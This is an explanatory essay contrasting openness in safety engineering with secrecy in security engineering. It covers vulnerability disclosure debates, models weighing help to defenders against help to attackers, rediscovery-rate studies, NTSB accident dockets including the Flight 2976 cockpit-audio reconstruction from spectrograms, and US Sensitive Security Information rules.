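# Openness in Safety Engineering and Secrecy in Security Engineering

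## Why safety engineers publish and security engineers withhold

Safety engineers try to keep systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices from harming people by accident. Security engineers try to protect systems from people who set out to misuse them. The two fields often deal with the same machine, but they developed opposite habits about sharing information. After an accident, safety engineers expect investigators to publish what failed and why. After a break-in, or when they find a flaw that would allow one, security engineers often keep the details within a small group because an attacker could use them too. These habits conflict wherever a computer controls something dangerous, because a document that helps other operators learn from a failure can also show an intruder how to attack the system.

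In *Security Informed Safety*, a paper from the consultancy Adelard, Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting a system's surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from them. They add that engineers can no longer treat the two separately, because an argument that a system is safe is incomplete if it ignores attacks.

### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. An overfull tank of solvent is a hazard whether a valve stuck or an intruder opened it. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use deliberately to make a system misbehave. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied security policy. This definition covers careless configuration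 as well as programming errors. The same flaw can matter to both fields. If a controller freezes when it receives a malformed message, the frozen controller is a hazard, and the bug is a vulnerability if someone on the network can send that message on purpose.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, but it need not do damage. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* explains that some exploits only demonstrate that a flaw exists.

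A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "this shutdown system is adequately safe", and split it into narrower claims until test results, field experience or code analysis can support or refute each one. Defence Standard 00-056 (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence's safety rules for contractors, ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. A thorough safety case is also a good inventory of the ways a system can go wrong, so releasing it can be contentious.

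Coordinated disclosure means privately telling a product's maker about a vulnerability, then publishing it after a fix or a deadline. People used to call this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* avoids that name because vendors and finders disagree about who is being irresponsible. Vendors blame finders who publish before a patch exists, and finders blame vendors who are slow to write one.

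### The case for publishing accidents

Publishing a report on how fast a relay wears out doesn't change that rate. Some readers will replace their relays, but nobody can use the data to make other relays wear out faster. Safety calculations depend on this stability. Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that safety engineers' failure models assume software will always fail in the same way, so that historical data can predict future failures.

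Serious accidents are also rare, so companies need to learn from each other's reports. *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle* (Lindhout and Reniers, 2022), a review of 98 sources, separates occupational risks, which are frequent and well understood, from disaster risks, which are rare, less well understood and potentially huge in their effects. A company can learn about falls from ladders from its own accident book, but it may run for decades without an explosion, and the first may destroy the plant. Companies therefore exchange lessons learned, codes of good practice and reports of near misses, either between two firms or across a whole industry.

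Attempts to conceal accidents would often fail anyway. Most accidents are obvious at once, as Menon and Vidalis note, while a security breach can continue with no visible sign.

### The case for withholding attack details

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, describes a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder found that he could put someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials, and the bank moved to fully online processing.

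Random wear on magnetic strips would almost never have produced a valid card for a stranger's account, but a person looking for a way in found one, and everyone he told could repeat it. Anderson and Needham's "Programming Satan's Computer" takes its title from this difference between Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, and Satan's, where an opponent makes them go wrong at the worst possible moment.

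In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) described how the danger from a vulnerability changes over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as word spreads, and rises by orders of magnitude once someone writes an exploit, because people with no skill can then run the attack and copy it for free. It falls when the maker issues a patch, but never to zero, since many users do not install it. Schneier called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". Safety engineers have no equivalent of the jump in danger that follows an exploit.

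Menon and Vidalis argue that past frequency is a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack, because that likelihood changes with public knowledge of the flaw and the availability of patches. It also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Safety engineers commonly multiply the likelihood of a failure by its consequence and treat the two as independent, but a worse consequence can make an attacker try harder.

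### One controller, two documents

An imaginary chemical plant has a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the normal plant controls and shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. The system's controller comes with two documents. The first is a failure-rate table, which lists two dangerous hidden failures per million hours of operation (an invented figure). These are failures that would stop the controller from acting but that nobody would notice until a test. The second is a maintenance override procedure, which technicians follow to suspend the automatic shutdown while they test or replace a sensor. It gives the switch position, the access code, the alarm that will sound and how to silence it.

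A plant with ten such controllers runs them for a combined 87,600 hours a year and should expect one hidden failure about every six years. If it finds two in five years, it cannot tell whether the controllers are worse than the published rate in the table or it was unlucky, because even at that rate two or more failures would occur in about 22% of five-year periods. An industry with 5,000 controllers should expect almost 90 failures a year, and if it pools its records, it will soon be able to detect a real difference from the published rate.

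The table also feeds the safety case. If technicians test each controller once a year, a hidden failure lasts six months on average, so the chance that a controller is out of action at any given moment is roughly the failure rate times half the test interval:

0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.9%

If the process becomes dangerous once in ten years, the two events should coincide about once in 1,100 years. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if they are independent. An intruder who can reach both the plant controls and the override can switch off the protection and then create the dangerous condition, so the 1,100-year estimate no longer applies.

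| Reader | Failure-rate table | Override procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own technicians | Can set test intervals | Cannot do maintenance without it |
| Operators of other plants | Can compare their own failures with it | Can spot a design fault, such as an override with no time limit |
| Rival manufacturers | Can use it to win customers | Learn little of value |
| An attacker | Learns how often hardware fails, but not when | Learns how to disable the shutdown at a chosen time |

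The table is therefore easy to publish. The procedure is a harder case, because operators elsewhere can learn from it. They mostly need to know that a technician can forget an active override, which leaves the plant running without protection. The manufacturer can warn everyone about this hazard and recommend a time limit without publishing the access code.

### Openness in security

Security engineering's best-known design rule limits what must be kept secret. The Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers in 1883, when the practical problem was securing the telegraph. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives them in English. The second is that a system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The third is that keys must be easy to remember and change. Under these two principles, only the key has to be secret,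 and its users can replace it after a theft. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the idea to "the enemy knows the system".

Engineers call the opposite approach "security through obscurity", usually as an insult. It means relying on the secrecy of a design, or of a known flaw, for protection. This works badly for the override procedure because every former technician knows the steps, and the manufacturer cannot change them at a thousand plants overnight. A designer following Kerckhoffs would assume that attackers have the manual and rely on something replaceable, such as a physical key or a code unique to each site.

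Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if its design leaks. People often take it to mean that designs should be public, but Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, treats publication as a separate question. He argues that following the principle is always wise, while publishing a design is useful only if outside experts are able and willing to examine it and others on the same side build similar systems and can learn from its mistakes. Cryptography meets both conditions, but missile guidance fails the second, so Schneier would keep it classified. The legal scholar Peter Swire later built a general model around this kind of weighing. Accident reports largely meet both conditions too, so safety engineers and cryptographers have more similar reasons to publish than the usual contrast between their fields suggests.

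Obscurity also has defenders, including Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped popularize the phrase "security through obscurity". He wrote in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* that hiding details provides some security, because attackers must work harder to discover them and may be detected while probing. He objected to relying on secrecy as the main protection, and to owners trying to keep a discovered flaw secret indefinitely. This view seems right for plants already running equipment whose designers never considered an attacker. Secrecy delays attacks on these plants, though it is hard to estimate for how long.

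### The full-disclosure debate

In the early years of computing, people who found a software flaw reported it privately to the vendor. CERT, which opened in 1988, checked such reports, passed them to vendors and published them only once a fix existed. According to Schneier, this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Some flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened the researchers who found them. Frustration with this led to the full-disclosure movement, whose members posted flaws, often with demonstration code, to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq to shame vendors into acting. The argument over disclosing flaws peaked in the autumn of 2001.

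*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre, and he wrote the essay after a year in which five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had done damage that he put in the billions of dollars. All five used vulnerabilities for which researchers had published such instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Vendors had issued patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, but few users had installed them. Culp argued that publication had therefore not moved users to protect themselves, and that an administrator can install a fix without knowing how the attack works.

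Schneier replied the following month that the researcher who publishes a flaw is not always the first to find it. Attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the vendor did. In *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) cite a weakness in the internet's domain name system that attackers may have known long before most defenders, and they think this delayed the cryptographic remedy. Schneier also defended demonstration code, because vendors had dismissed flaws as theoretical until someone showed them a working attack.

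Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their language suggests. Both wanted the vendor told first, and both condemned the release of ready-made attack tools. Schneier also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws are hard to fix and their misuse would cause serious harm. That exception covers much of the equipment that safety engineers look after. The two men still disagreed about demonstration code and about what to do when a vendor stalls. Schneier wanted researchers to announce a publication date a few weeks ahead and keep to it, while Culp's essay set no limit.

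Neither essay has enough evidence to settle the question. The copied file names are good proof that the people who wrote the worms used published material, but we cannot infer from them how many worms would have appeared without it. Schneier's claim that disclosure had reformed the software industry is based on an insider's recollection. Delay also does not always mean that a vendor is stalling. Researchers at Oulu University in Finland found flaws in a widely used network-management protocol in October 2001, but held back because the problem was so large. According to Crypto-Gram, CERT blamed the long wait on the number of vendors involved.

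### Confidentiality in safety

Safety engineers have never published everything. Accident reports are public far more often than safety cases. Defence Standard 00-056 requires a contractor to pass safety information to the ministry, to regulators and to other organisations named in the contract, where they need it to meet their own safety responsibilities. The standard does not include the public among these recipients, and it requires the contractor to consider security risks to the confidentiality of the information. Lindhout and Reniers found that regulators and companies in the chemical, nuclear and building industries may inform even workers only on a "need-to-know basis".

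People withhold safety and security information for at least three different reasons, and they often give one when they mean another.

The reason for secrecy discussed so far is that publishing facts about a system can help attackers. This reason weakens once users have installed a fix or attackers have found the flaw themselves.

Safety investigators withhold some facts about people so that those who report mistakes will remain candid. A technician who expects to be punished for admitting a mistake will stop admitting mistakes, and others won't be able to learn from them. Accident investigators therefore restrict the release of cockpit recordings, and confidential reporting schemes remove names before they share a report. The technical content may be harmless to publish, but the promise of confidentiality still applies after a software flaw is patched.

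The third reason for withholding information is to protect commercial or legal interests. Lindhout and Reniers list companies afraid that competitors will discover their trade secrets, hospitals worried about their reputations, and organisations reluctant to alert the authorities, who might withdraw a licence. Researchers can also have legal reasons to withhold their findings. Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption system in 2001 but, Schneier reports, did not publish it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and customers could not judge who was right.

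Companies can easily cite security to protect their commercial interests. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep telephone companies' reports of network outages secret, because terrorists could use them as a "virtual road map". *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (Schneier, 2004) notes that the telephone companies loudly agreed, and that the same reports let customers compare how reliable the companies were. The department may still have been right, since a report that identifies a single critical cable might well help a saboteur. But the companies' commercial interest in secrecy is a reason to ask what each item in a report would add to an attacker's knowledge.

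The same question applies to the imaginary plant. A manufacturer that withholds the failure-rate table "for security reasons" is probably worried about its rivals, because an attacker would gain so little from it. Security is a much more believable reason for withholding the override procedure. If a technician reports leaving an override on all weekend, the plant can tell the whole industry what happened without naming the technician.

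## How to weigh help to defenders against help to attackers

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, published a model for reconciling two slogans. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire's model is meant to help decide which slogan applies to a given fact. Other researchers were meanwhile trying to measure the chance that an attacker will find a flaw without help, which any such decision depends on.

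### Two effects and four cases

According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire separates two effects of disclosing a fact. Disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases. Swire named one of them after open source software, whose code anyone may read. The examples below use the imaginary chemical plant and are not Swire's.

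| Case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The failure-rate table |
| Military | High | Low | The access code for the override |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new flaw in a controller that many plants use |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The controller's sales brochure |

Swire concluded that secrecy suits an army because it can identify its own soldiers and order them to improve a defence. Disclosure does more good when there are many independent users, there is no way to tell the friendly ones without also telling attackers, and nobody can order users to install a fix. This describes browser users well but plant operators only in part, since a manufacturer can often write to its customers privately but cannot make them stop production to install a patch.

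### What keeps a hidden defence useful

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the same ideas, explains the reasoning with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but not someone who has already seen it or been told about it. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how many attacks it faces, what attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks.

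Software usually does badly on the first three counts. Swire reported that US military computers faced more than 10,000 attacks a month, and that hackers could tell each other about a successful one with almost no effort. Surveillance is an exception, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. He also thought hidden defences might protect systems like the power grid, where an attacker cannot rehearse a full attack and see how the control centres respond.

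Attackers don't always learn as quickly as they could. Security experts told Swire that many intruders follow someone else's script and get stuck if a step fails. He took this as a reason to delay announcing a flaw until a patch exists, even though a skilled attacker might already know about the flaw.

Swire also considered how openness affects a defence over time, since a company has more reason to fix flaws that its customers can see. His 2006 follow-up, summarised in the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, adds that owners think about their competitors too. An owner may therefore disclose much less, or much more, than would be best for everyone.

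### Objections to the model

Swire posted a draft of the 2004 paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, many of whose readers found software flaws for a living. The harshest critic, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity, called the draft "academic fluff" in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) and argued that analogies between physical and computer security do not work. People notice a stolen chair, but they may not notice that someone has broken into their computer.

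Aitel particularly disliked Swire's example of a program with a dozen ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Swire had written that a hacker with only one copy would not dare to experiment. Aitel pointed out that researchers can run the same copy as many times as they like, because they control the computer and can always return the program to its earlier state.

Swire (2004) replied on the list that computer attacks often differ from physical ones because they are so numerous and because attackers learn from each attempt and talk to each other. He said that Aitel's point about unlimited attempts supported this. Aitel answered that Swire was using "attack" for two activities, breaking into someone else's machine and studying a program on one's own machine.

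Swire seems right that unlimited attempts weaken secrecy, but Aitel's distinction is useful for safety equipment. Someone who buys a second-hand controller can study it for months without any plant noticing, but cannot learn a particular plant's wiring, alarm settings or staff routines that way. Facts about a site should therefore stay secret longer than facts about a product.

David Byrden made a simpler objection in a message forwarded in Farber (2004), *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. He argued that disclosure is a matter of degree and that people who favour it do not want to disclose everything, since even a cipher that follows Kerckhoffs's principle has a secret key. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* also argues that engineers should choose carefully which secrets they rely on. It adds that one reason to prefer keys is that engineers can calculate how long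 an attacker would need to guess one. A troopship's route is a worse secret, but the navy has to rely on it. Byrden's objection is easy to accommodate by applying Swire's two questions to each fact in a document separately.

The model's lack of numbers is harder to deal with. Shostack observed in *Swire on Disclosure* that the model ranks its variables only as high or low, and that a defender who underestimates what attackers are learning will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate.

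### How often two people find the same flaw

Publishing a flaw does little harm if attackers already know about it and a lot if they would never have found it. Swire's contacts in the software industry told him that finding a new vulnerability takes expertise and a lot of work. Aitel was less impressed, and noted that most people who do it earn more than a petrol-station attendant but less than a first-year lawyer.

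Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a well-meaning researcher who has just found a flaw and must decide whether to tell the vendor or keep quiet. If he tells the vendor, it publishes a fix, attackers read the announcement, and they attack everyone who is slow to install it. Rescorla called the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw. That attacker and his friends then exploit it privately, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the vendor publishes a fix, after which the public attacks follow anyway. If p is the probability of rediscovery, telling the vendor reduces the expected cost only when

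p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This is a demanding condition. If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla reasoned that p can be no higher than the share of a program's vulnerabilities that anyone ever finds. To estimate this share, he looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) describes Rescorla's data, which came from a public database. Rescorla counted the flaws found each quarter in single versions of four operating systems, and studied the ages of 1,391 vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002. The quarterly counts did not fit a model in which the supply runs down. For the whole set, the more optimistic of two curves put a vulnerability's half-life at about two and a half years. Rescorla inferred that the supply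 was very large and rediscovery unlikely.

The inference holds only if people find flaws in a more or less random order. Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla on a mailing list that long experience suggested researchers instead tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and needed more study.

Ozment thought the database was a poor guide because its dates could be wrong by months and many vulnerabilities were missing. He dated the flaws in one version of the OpenBSD operating system himself and found signs that the number of undiscovered flaws was falling. With more data, he and a colleague later found that the decline was slower than he had first estimated. He also checked Microsoft's patch announcements and other vulnerability reports for flaws that more than one person had found. From this evidence, which he described as rough, he concluded that independent rediscovery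 within a fairly short time was common enough that the calculation should include it.

Two larger studies followed in 2017. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that were not public when the exploits' owners acquired or developed them. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, quotes RAND as finding that a vulnerability stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, with about a 5.7% chance each year that someone else would find it. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and other widely used software. They reported in July that 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities had a second finder within a year, and issued a revised version of the paper in October.

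These rates probably differ largely because the samples differ. Exploit developers have good reason to collect flaws that others are unlikely to find, while a popular browser attracts many researchers looking for rewards. Neither study could count discoveries that stayed secret. Naked Security, a blog run by the security company Sophos, pointed out that the true rate may be much higher than one rediscovery dataset shows, because criminals do not share their findings.

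All these studies also predate the large-scale use of AI to find vulnerabilities. AI tools could raise the rediscovery rate considerably, because people who run the same model on the same code may well get similar results. If the tools find a larger share of the flaws in a program, Rescorla's upper limit on p also rises. A calculation made today should therefore cover a wide range of rates.

### An illustrative calculation

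The following invented figures compare a browser with a plant controller in device-days of exposure. One device-day is one device going unprotected for one day while attackers know the flaw.

- There are 1,000 devices of each kind. The finder tells the maker on day 0, and the maker releases a fix on day 60.
- Browser users install the fix at a steady rate over 28 days. Plants install it at shutdowns spread evenly over three years.
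- The chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw is either 5% or 80% a year. Once one attacker knows, they all do.
- The finder publishes on day 30, on day 90 or never. Publication informs every attacker at once, but the fix by itself tells them nothing.

If the finder publishes on day 90, for example, about 973 controllers are still unpatched, and that number falls steadily to zero over the next 1,065 days. This gives 973 × 1,065 ÷ 2, or about 518,000 device-days. The risk of rediscovery before day 90 adds 600 to 16,000 device-days.

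| Device | Publication | Exposure at 5% rediscovery | Exposure at 80% rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Day 30 | 44,000 | 46,000 |
| Browser | Day 90 | 400 | 11,000 |
| Browser | Never | 400 | 11,000 |
| Controller | Day 30 | 578,000 | 579,000 |
| Controller | Day 90 | 518,000 | 534,000 |
| Controller | Never | 32,000 | 416,000 |

Publishing the browser flaw on day 90 is as safe as never publishing it, because the last user installed the fix on day 88. The same deadline protects few of the controllers, because most of them are still unpatched on day 90.

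Silence is never worse than publication in this table, even when rediscovery is almost certain, because publication does nothing for the defenders. Suppose instead that half the plants read the announcement and immediately install a filter that blocks the attacker's message. Publishing on day 90 then gives about 260,000 device-days at a rediscovery rate of 5% a year and 275,000 at 80%. Silence is still much better at the low rate (32,000) but worse at the high one (416,000). Publishing becomes the better choice when the rediscovery rate exceeds about 47% a year.

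Whether publication is better than silence also depends heavily on how many plants install the filter. At 80% rediscovery, publishing on day 90 is better if at least 23% of the plants install it, but at 5% rediscovery, at least 94% would have to.

The assumption that attackers learn nothing from a fix is just as important. Attackers can often work out what changed by comparing the old and new versions of a program. If they do so on day 60, staying silent leaves about 548,000 device-days of exposure at the 5% rate, compared with 289,000 if the finder publishes on day 90 and half the plants install the filter. So once the fix is out, a finder who stays silent may be keeping the flaw secret only from the operators.

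A deadline can also make the maker work faster. If the browser's maker would have taken until day 180 without one, the harm from silence would be 2,600 device-days at the low rate and 64,000 at the high one, compared with 400 and 11,000 with publication on day 90. Ozment cites research by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication makes vendors release patches sooner and more likely to release one at all, but also increases the number of attacks.

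*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, found that full disclosure made attacks start earlier but did not change their total number. Researchers reported on an LSE blog that attackers also gave up earlier, and attributed this to defenders deploying countermeasures faster. Plants that can change their equipment only during a shutdown may not be able to respond as quickly.

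### Adding the accidents

Rescorla counted only the cost of intrusions. A safety engineer would add the accidents that publication could prevent. A faulty network card could by chance send the malformed message that freezes a controller, and a plant that has installed the filter is protected from the card as well as from an intruder. With A as the expected cost of the accidents prevented, Rescorla's condition becomes

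p × (C_priv + C_pub) + A > C_pub

If A is large enough, the finder should publish even when no attacker would ever have rediscovered the flaw.

In the controller example, the filter case least favourable to publication has 5% rediscovery and only half the plants responding. In that case, publishing on day 90 adds about 228,000 device-days of exposure to informed attackers, while the filters protect controllers from accidental messages for about 259,000 device-days. If accidents from the two causes are equally serious, publication prevents more harm than it causes as long as the daily risk from accidental messages is at least 88% of the daily risk from informed attackers. That condition might easily be met if a common type of network fault can produce the message, but not if nobody would ever send it by accident.

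The rediscovery studies did not measure A, and secrecy makes it harder to measure. An operator who has never heard of the flaw will probably record a frozen controller as an ordinary hardware failure, so the industry's records will make the hazard look rarer than it is.

The manufacturer can sometimes prevent the accidents without giving attackers much help, as with the time limit on the maintenance override. The malformed message is harder to block safely, because a filter needs rules that identify the message, and anyone who obtains those rules may be able to reconstruct it.

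## Public accident investigation and its protected records

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, publishes its conclusions and the engineering reports, photographs and hearing transcripts that support them. The board also withholds some records, but its own reasons for doing so have almost nothing to do with attackers. A separate body of law, which grew out of the airline hijackings of the early 1970s, covers facts that an attacker could use.

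### From wreckage to final report

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo jet, tore away from the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. According to the NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), investigators travelled to Louisville the next day to document the site and collect evidence that would soon disappear. They also invited seven organisations to join the investigation as "parties": the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), UPS, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Collins Aerospace and two unions. The parties know the aircraft best, but the findings could harm most of them, so NTSB staff write the final report.

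The board published a preliminary report and, in January 2026, an update. It then opened the public docket, its file of factual evidence, for a hearing on 19 and 20 May. In closing remarks at the hearing, the NTSB (2026) set out the remaining steps. The parties had until 19 June to correct the transcript, which would join the exhibits in the docket. Staff would then analyse the evidence, draft recommendations and present the final report to the board at a public meeting, by May 2027 if possible. The board can issue urgent recommendations at any time before that.

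The docket holds evidence. According to an NTSB notice about an earlier crash, the analysis, probable cause and recommendations come later, in the final report. Wood (2009) reported in *NTSB puts accident dockets online* that the board began posting all its public dockets on its website on 1 June 2009.

Other operators can learn a lot from a docket before the final report appears. On 1 July 2026 the board posted documents showing that UPS had never required the detailed bearing inspections that Boeing had recommended years earlier. UPS replied in its submission that Boeing had wrongly said a failed bearing would not endanger the flight. Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that Boeing and FAA officials had admitted at the hearing that they misunderstood the risk. An engineer who maintains a similar engine mount could compare these accounts before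 the board decides who was right.

### Records that stay closed

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the basic international rules for air accident investigation. Under Annex 13, investigators work to prevent accidents and do not assign blame or liability. It also protects certain records, including cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical information and investigators' opinions. A country should not release these records for purposes other than accident investigation, such as a prosecution, unless an authority it has designated decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. These limits help keep witnesses candid, as confidentiality does in pilots' reporting schemes.

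Under U.S. law (*49 USC 1114*), the NTSB must give a copy of its records to anyone who asks, with a few exceptions.

| Record | What the public can get | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice or video recording | Never the recording, but the relevant parts of a transcript once the board holds a hearing or puts most of its factual reports in the docket | Privacy and candour |
| Trade secrets | Only what people need to protect health and safety, normally after the owner has had a chance to comment | Commercial interest |
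| Safety information that someone volunteers outside an accident investigation | Nothing, if the board finds that release would discourage others from volunteering it | Candour |
| Records of US help with a foreign air accident investigation | The records, once the other country issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first | The other country's control of its investigation |

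The NTSB may refer to cockpit recordings and foreign evidence in a safety recommendation at any time, so it can share a lesson without releasing the record. It also withholds drafts, autopsy reports and graphic photographs of injuries, according to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*. A requester can appeal a refusal to the board's managing director and then go to federal court.

The board can withhold security information under one sentence of section 1114, which excuses it from releasing anything that another federal law protects. None of the other exceptions deals with attackers.

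### The cockpit audio of Flight 2976

Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban on releasing recordings to the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in 1988. Before take-off, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and about getting the conversation on the recorder in case they crashed. The plane crashed moments later because they had not set the wing flaps and slats properly. The released audio humiliated the pilots and the airline, and Congress responded with the ban.

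The recording from Flight 2976 contained a high-pitched ringing that began just after the aircraft's nose lifted. Investigators could not identify it, so they made spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. The board published these in a PDF in the docket, along with a transcript of the cockpit conversation.

To make a spectrogram, software cuts a recording into short overlapping slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. The picture leaves out the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. A computer can search for phases that fit, even though the original sound looks unrecoverable without them, because the slices overlap and most guesses would not match the picture. One method starts with arbitrary phases, combines them with the published strengths to produce a sound, and makes a new spectrogram from that sound. It keeps the new phases,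 restores the published strengths and repeats until the sound settles. The aviation magazine MiGFlug's *Spectrogram Leak Cracks Open the Black Box* (2026) identifies this as the Griffin–Lim method, which dates from 1984.

Scott Manley, an engineer, pilot and YouTuber, noticed the images and wrote on social media that the board had probably released cockpit audio by accident. Some of his followers took this as a challenge. John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines and says he knows nothing about audio, rebuilt the sound in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not post the result, but others posted theirs. Skores reported in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that the clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and included sounds from NTSB tests on another aircraft.

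The board took its whole docket system offline on Thursday 21 May (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*). The closure affected thousands of investigations. By the end of the month the board had reopened most of the files, including the one on Flight 2976, but 41 were still under review. By 1 July it was adding documents to the Flight 2976 file again. It does not appear to have announced what happened to those 41 files.

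Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, defended the ban as protecting privacy, the integrity of investigations and the families of the dead. Nobody could use the audio to attack an aircraft. The transcript had already given the public the relevant words, so the clips mainly added the pilots' voices. Manley thought the clips made the crew sound calmer and more professional than the transcript did. That may be true, but the next crew may sound frightened, and pilots who expect strangers to hear them might speak less freely, though there is no evidence yet that they do.

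Manley later said he should have thought harder before speculating in public, or simply told the NTSB. Telling the NTSB would have been coordinated disclosure, and the board might have quietly replaced one PDF instead of closing every file. A spokesperson told CNN that nobody had known it was possible to recreate audio from a picture, although the mathematics for doing so was 42 years old. The staff who cleared the PDF had presumably checked that it was not a recording, but not whether someone could turn it into one. The board could probably have published only a narrow band of frequencies that showed the ringing and left out most of the speech.

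### Sensitive Security Information

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is a US legal category of unclassified transport security information that may go only to people who need it. The House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014) traces its origin to 1970, when hijackers blew up four airliners. The government responded with air marshals and passenger screening, which would work less well if hijackers knew the details. The Air Transportation Security Act of 1974 therefore let the FAA withhold information whose release would endanger air travellers, even when requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Early rules covered information such as hijacker profiles, baggage screening and explosive detectors.

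The category of sensitive security information (SSI) grew after each major attack. After the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, the FAA extended it to systemic weaknesses in aviation and limited access to people with a "need to know". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the main authority over SSI to the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

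The current rule, the TSA's *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2004), is Part 1520 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers information from security activities whose release would harm transport security, invade someone's privacy or reveal a trade secret. The same label can therefore indicate a security risk or a commercial one. The rule then lists sixteen categories, including security plans, vulnerability assessments, threat information, the performance of screening equipment, staff training materials and research results. The last category is anything else the TSA or the Secretary of Transportation decides to include.

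Most of this information becomes secret without an official's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Security Information and Transportation Security* (2004) describes SSI as "born" protected. Officials who classify a military document must determine that it meets set criteria, then choose one of three levels of secrecy. SSI has only one level, and the rules at the time set no general date for its release.

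Sensitive security information (SSI) is easier to access than classified information. Airlines, airports, shipping companies, their contractors and the lawyers who advise them can see SSI if they need it for transport security work or to deal with the legal requirements. Government employees can see what their official duties require, and congressional committees can also receive SSI. Nobody needs a security clearance, although the TSA may ask for a background check. Anyone who leaks SSI faces a civil penalty, and a federal employee who does so may also lose their job.

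An outsider can request a document under the Freedom of Information Act and may receive it with passages redacted. A 2006 appropriations act also requires the government to release SSI more than three years old on request, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that it must stay secret. Anyone contesting a TSA order in court must petition a federal court of appeals, because trial courts cannot review it.

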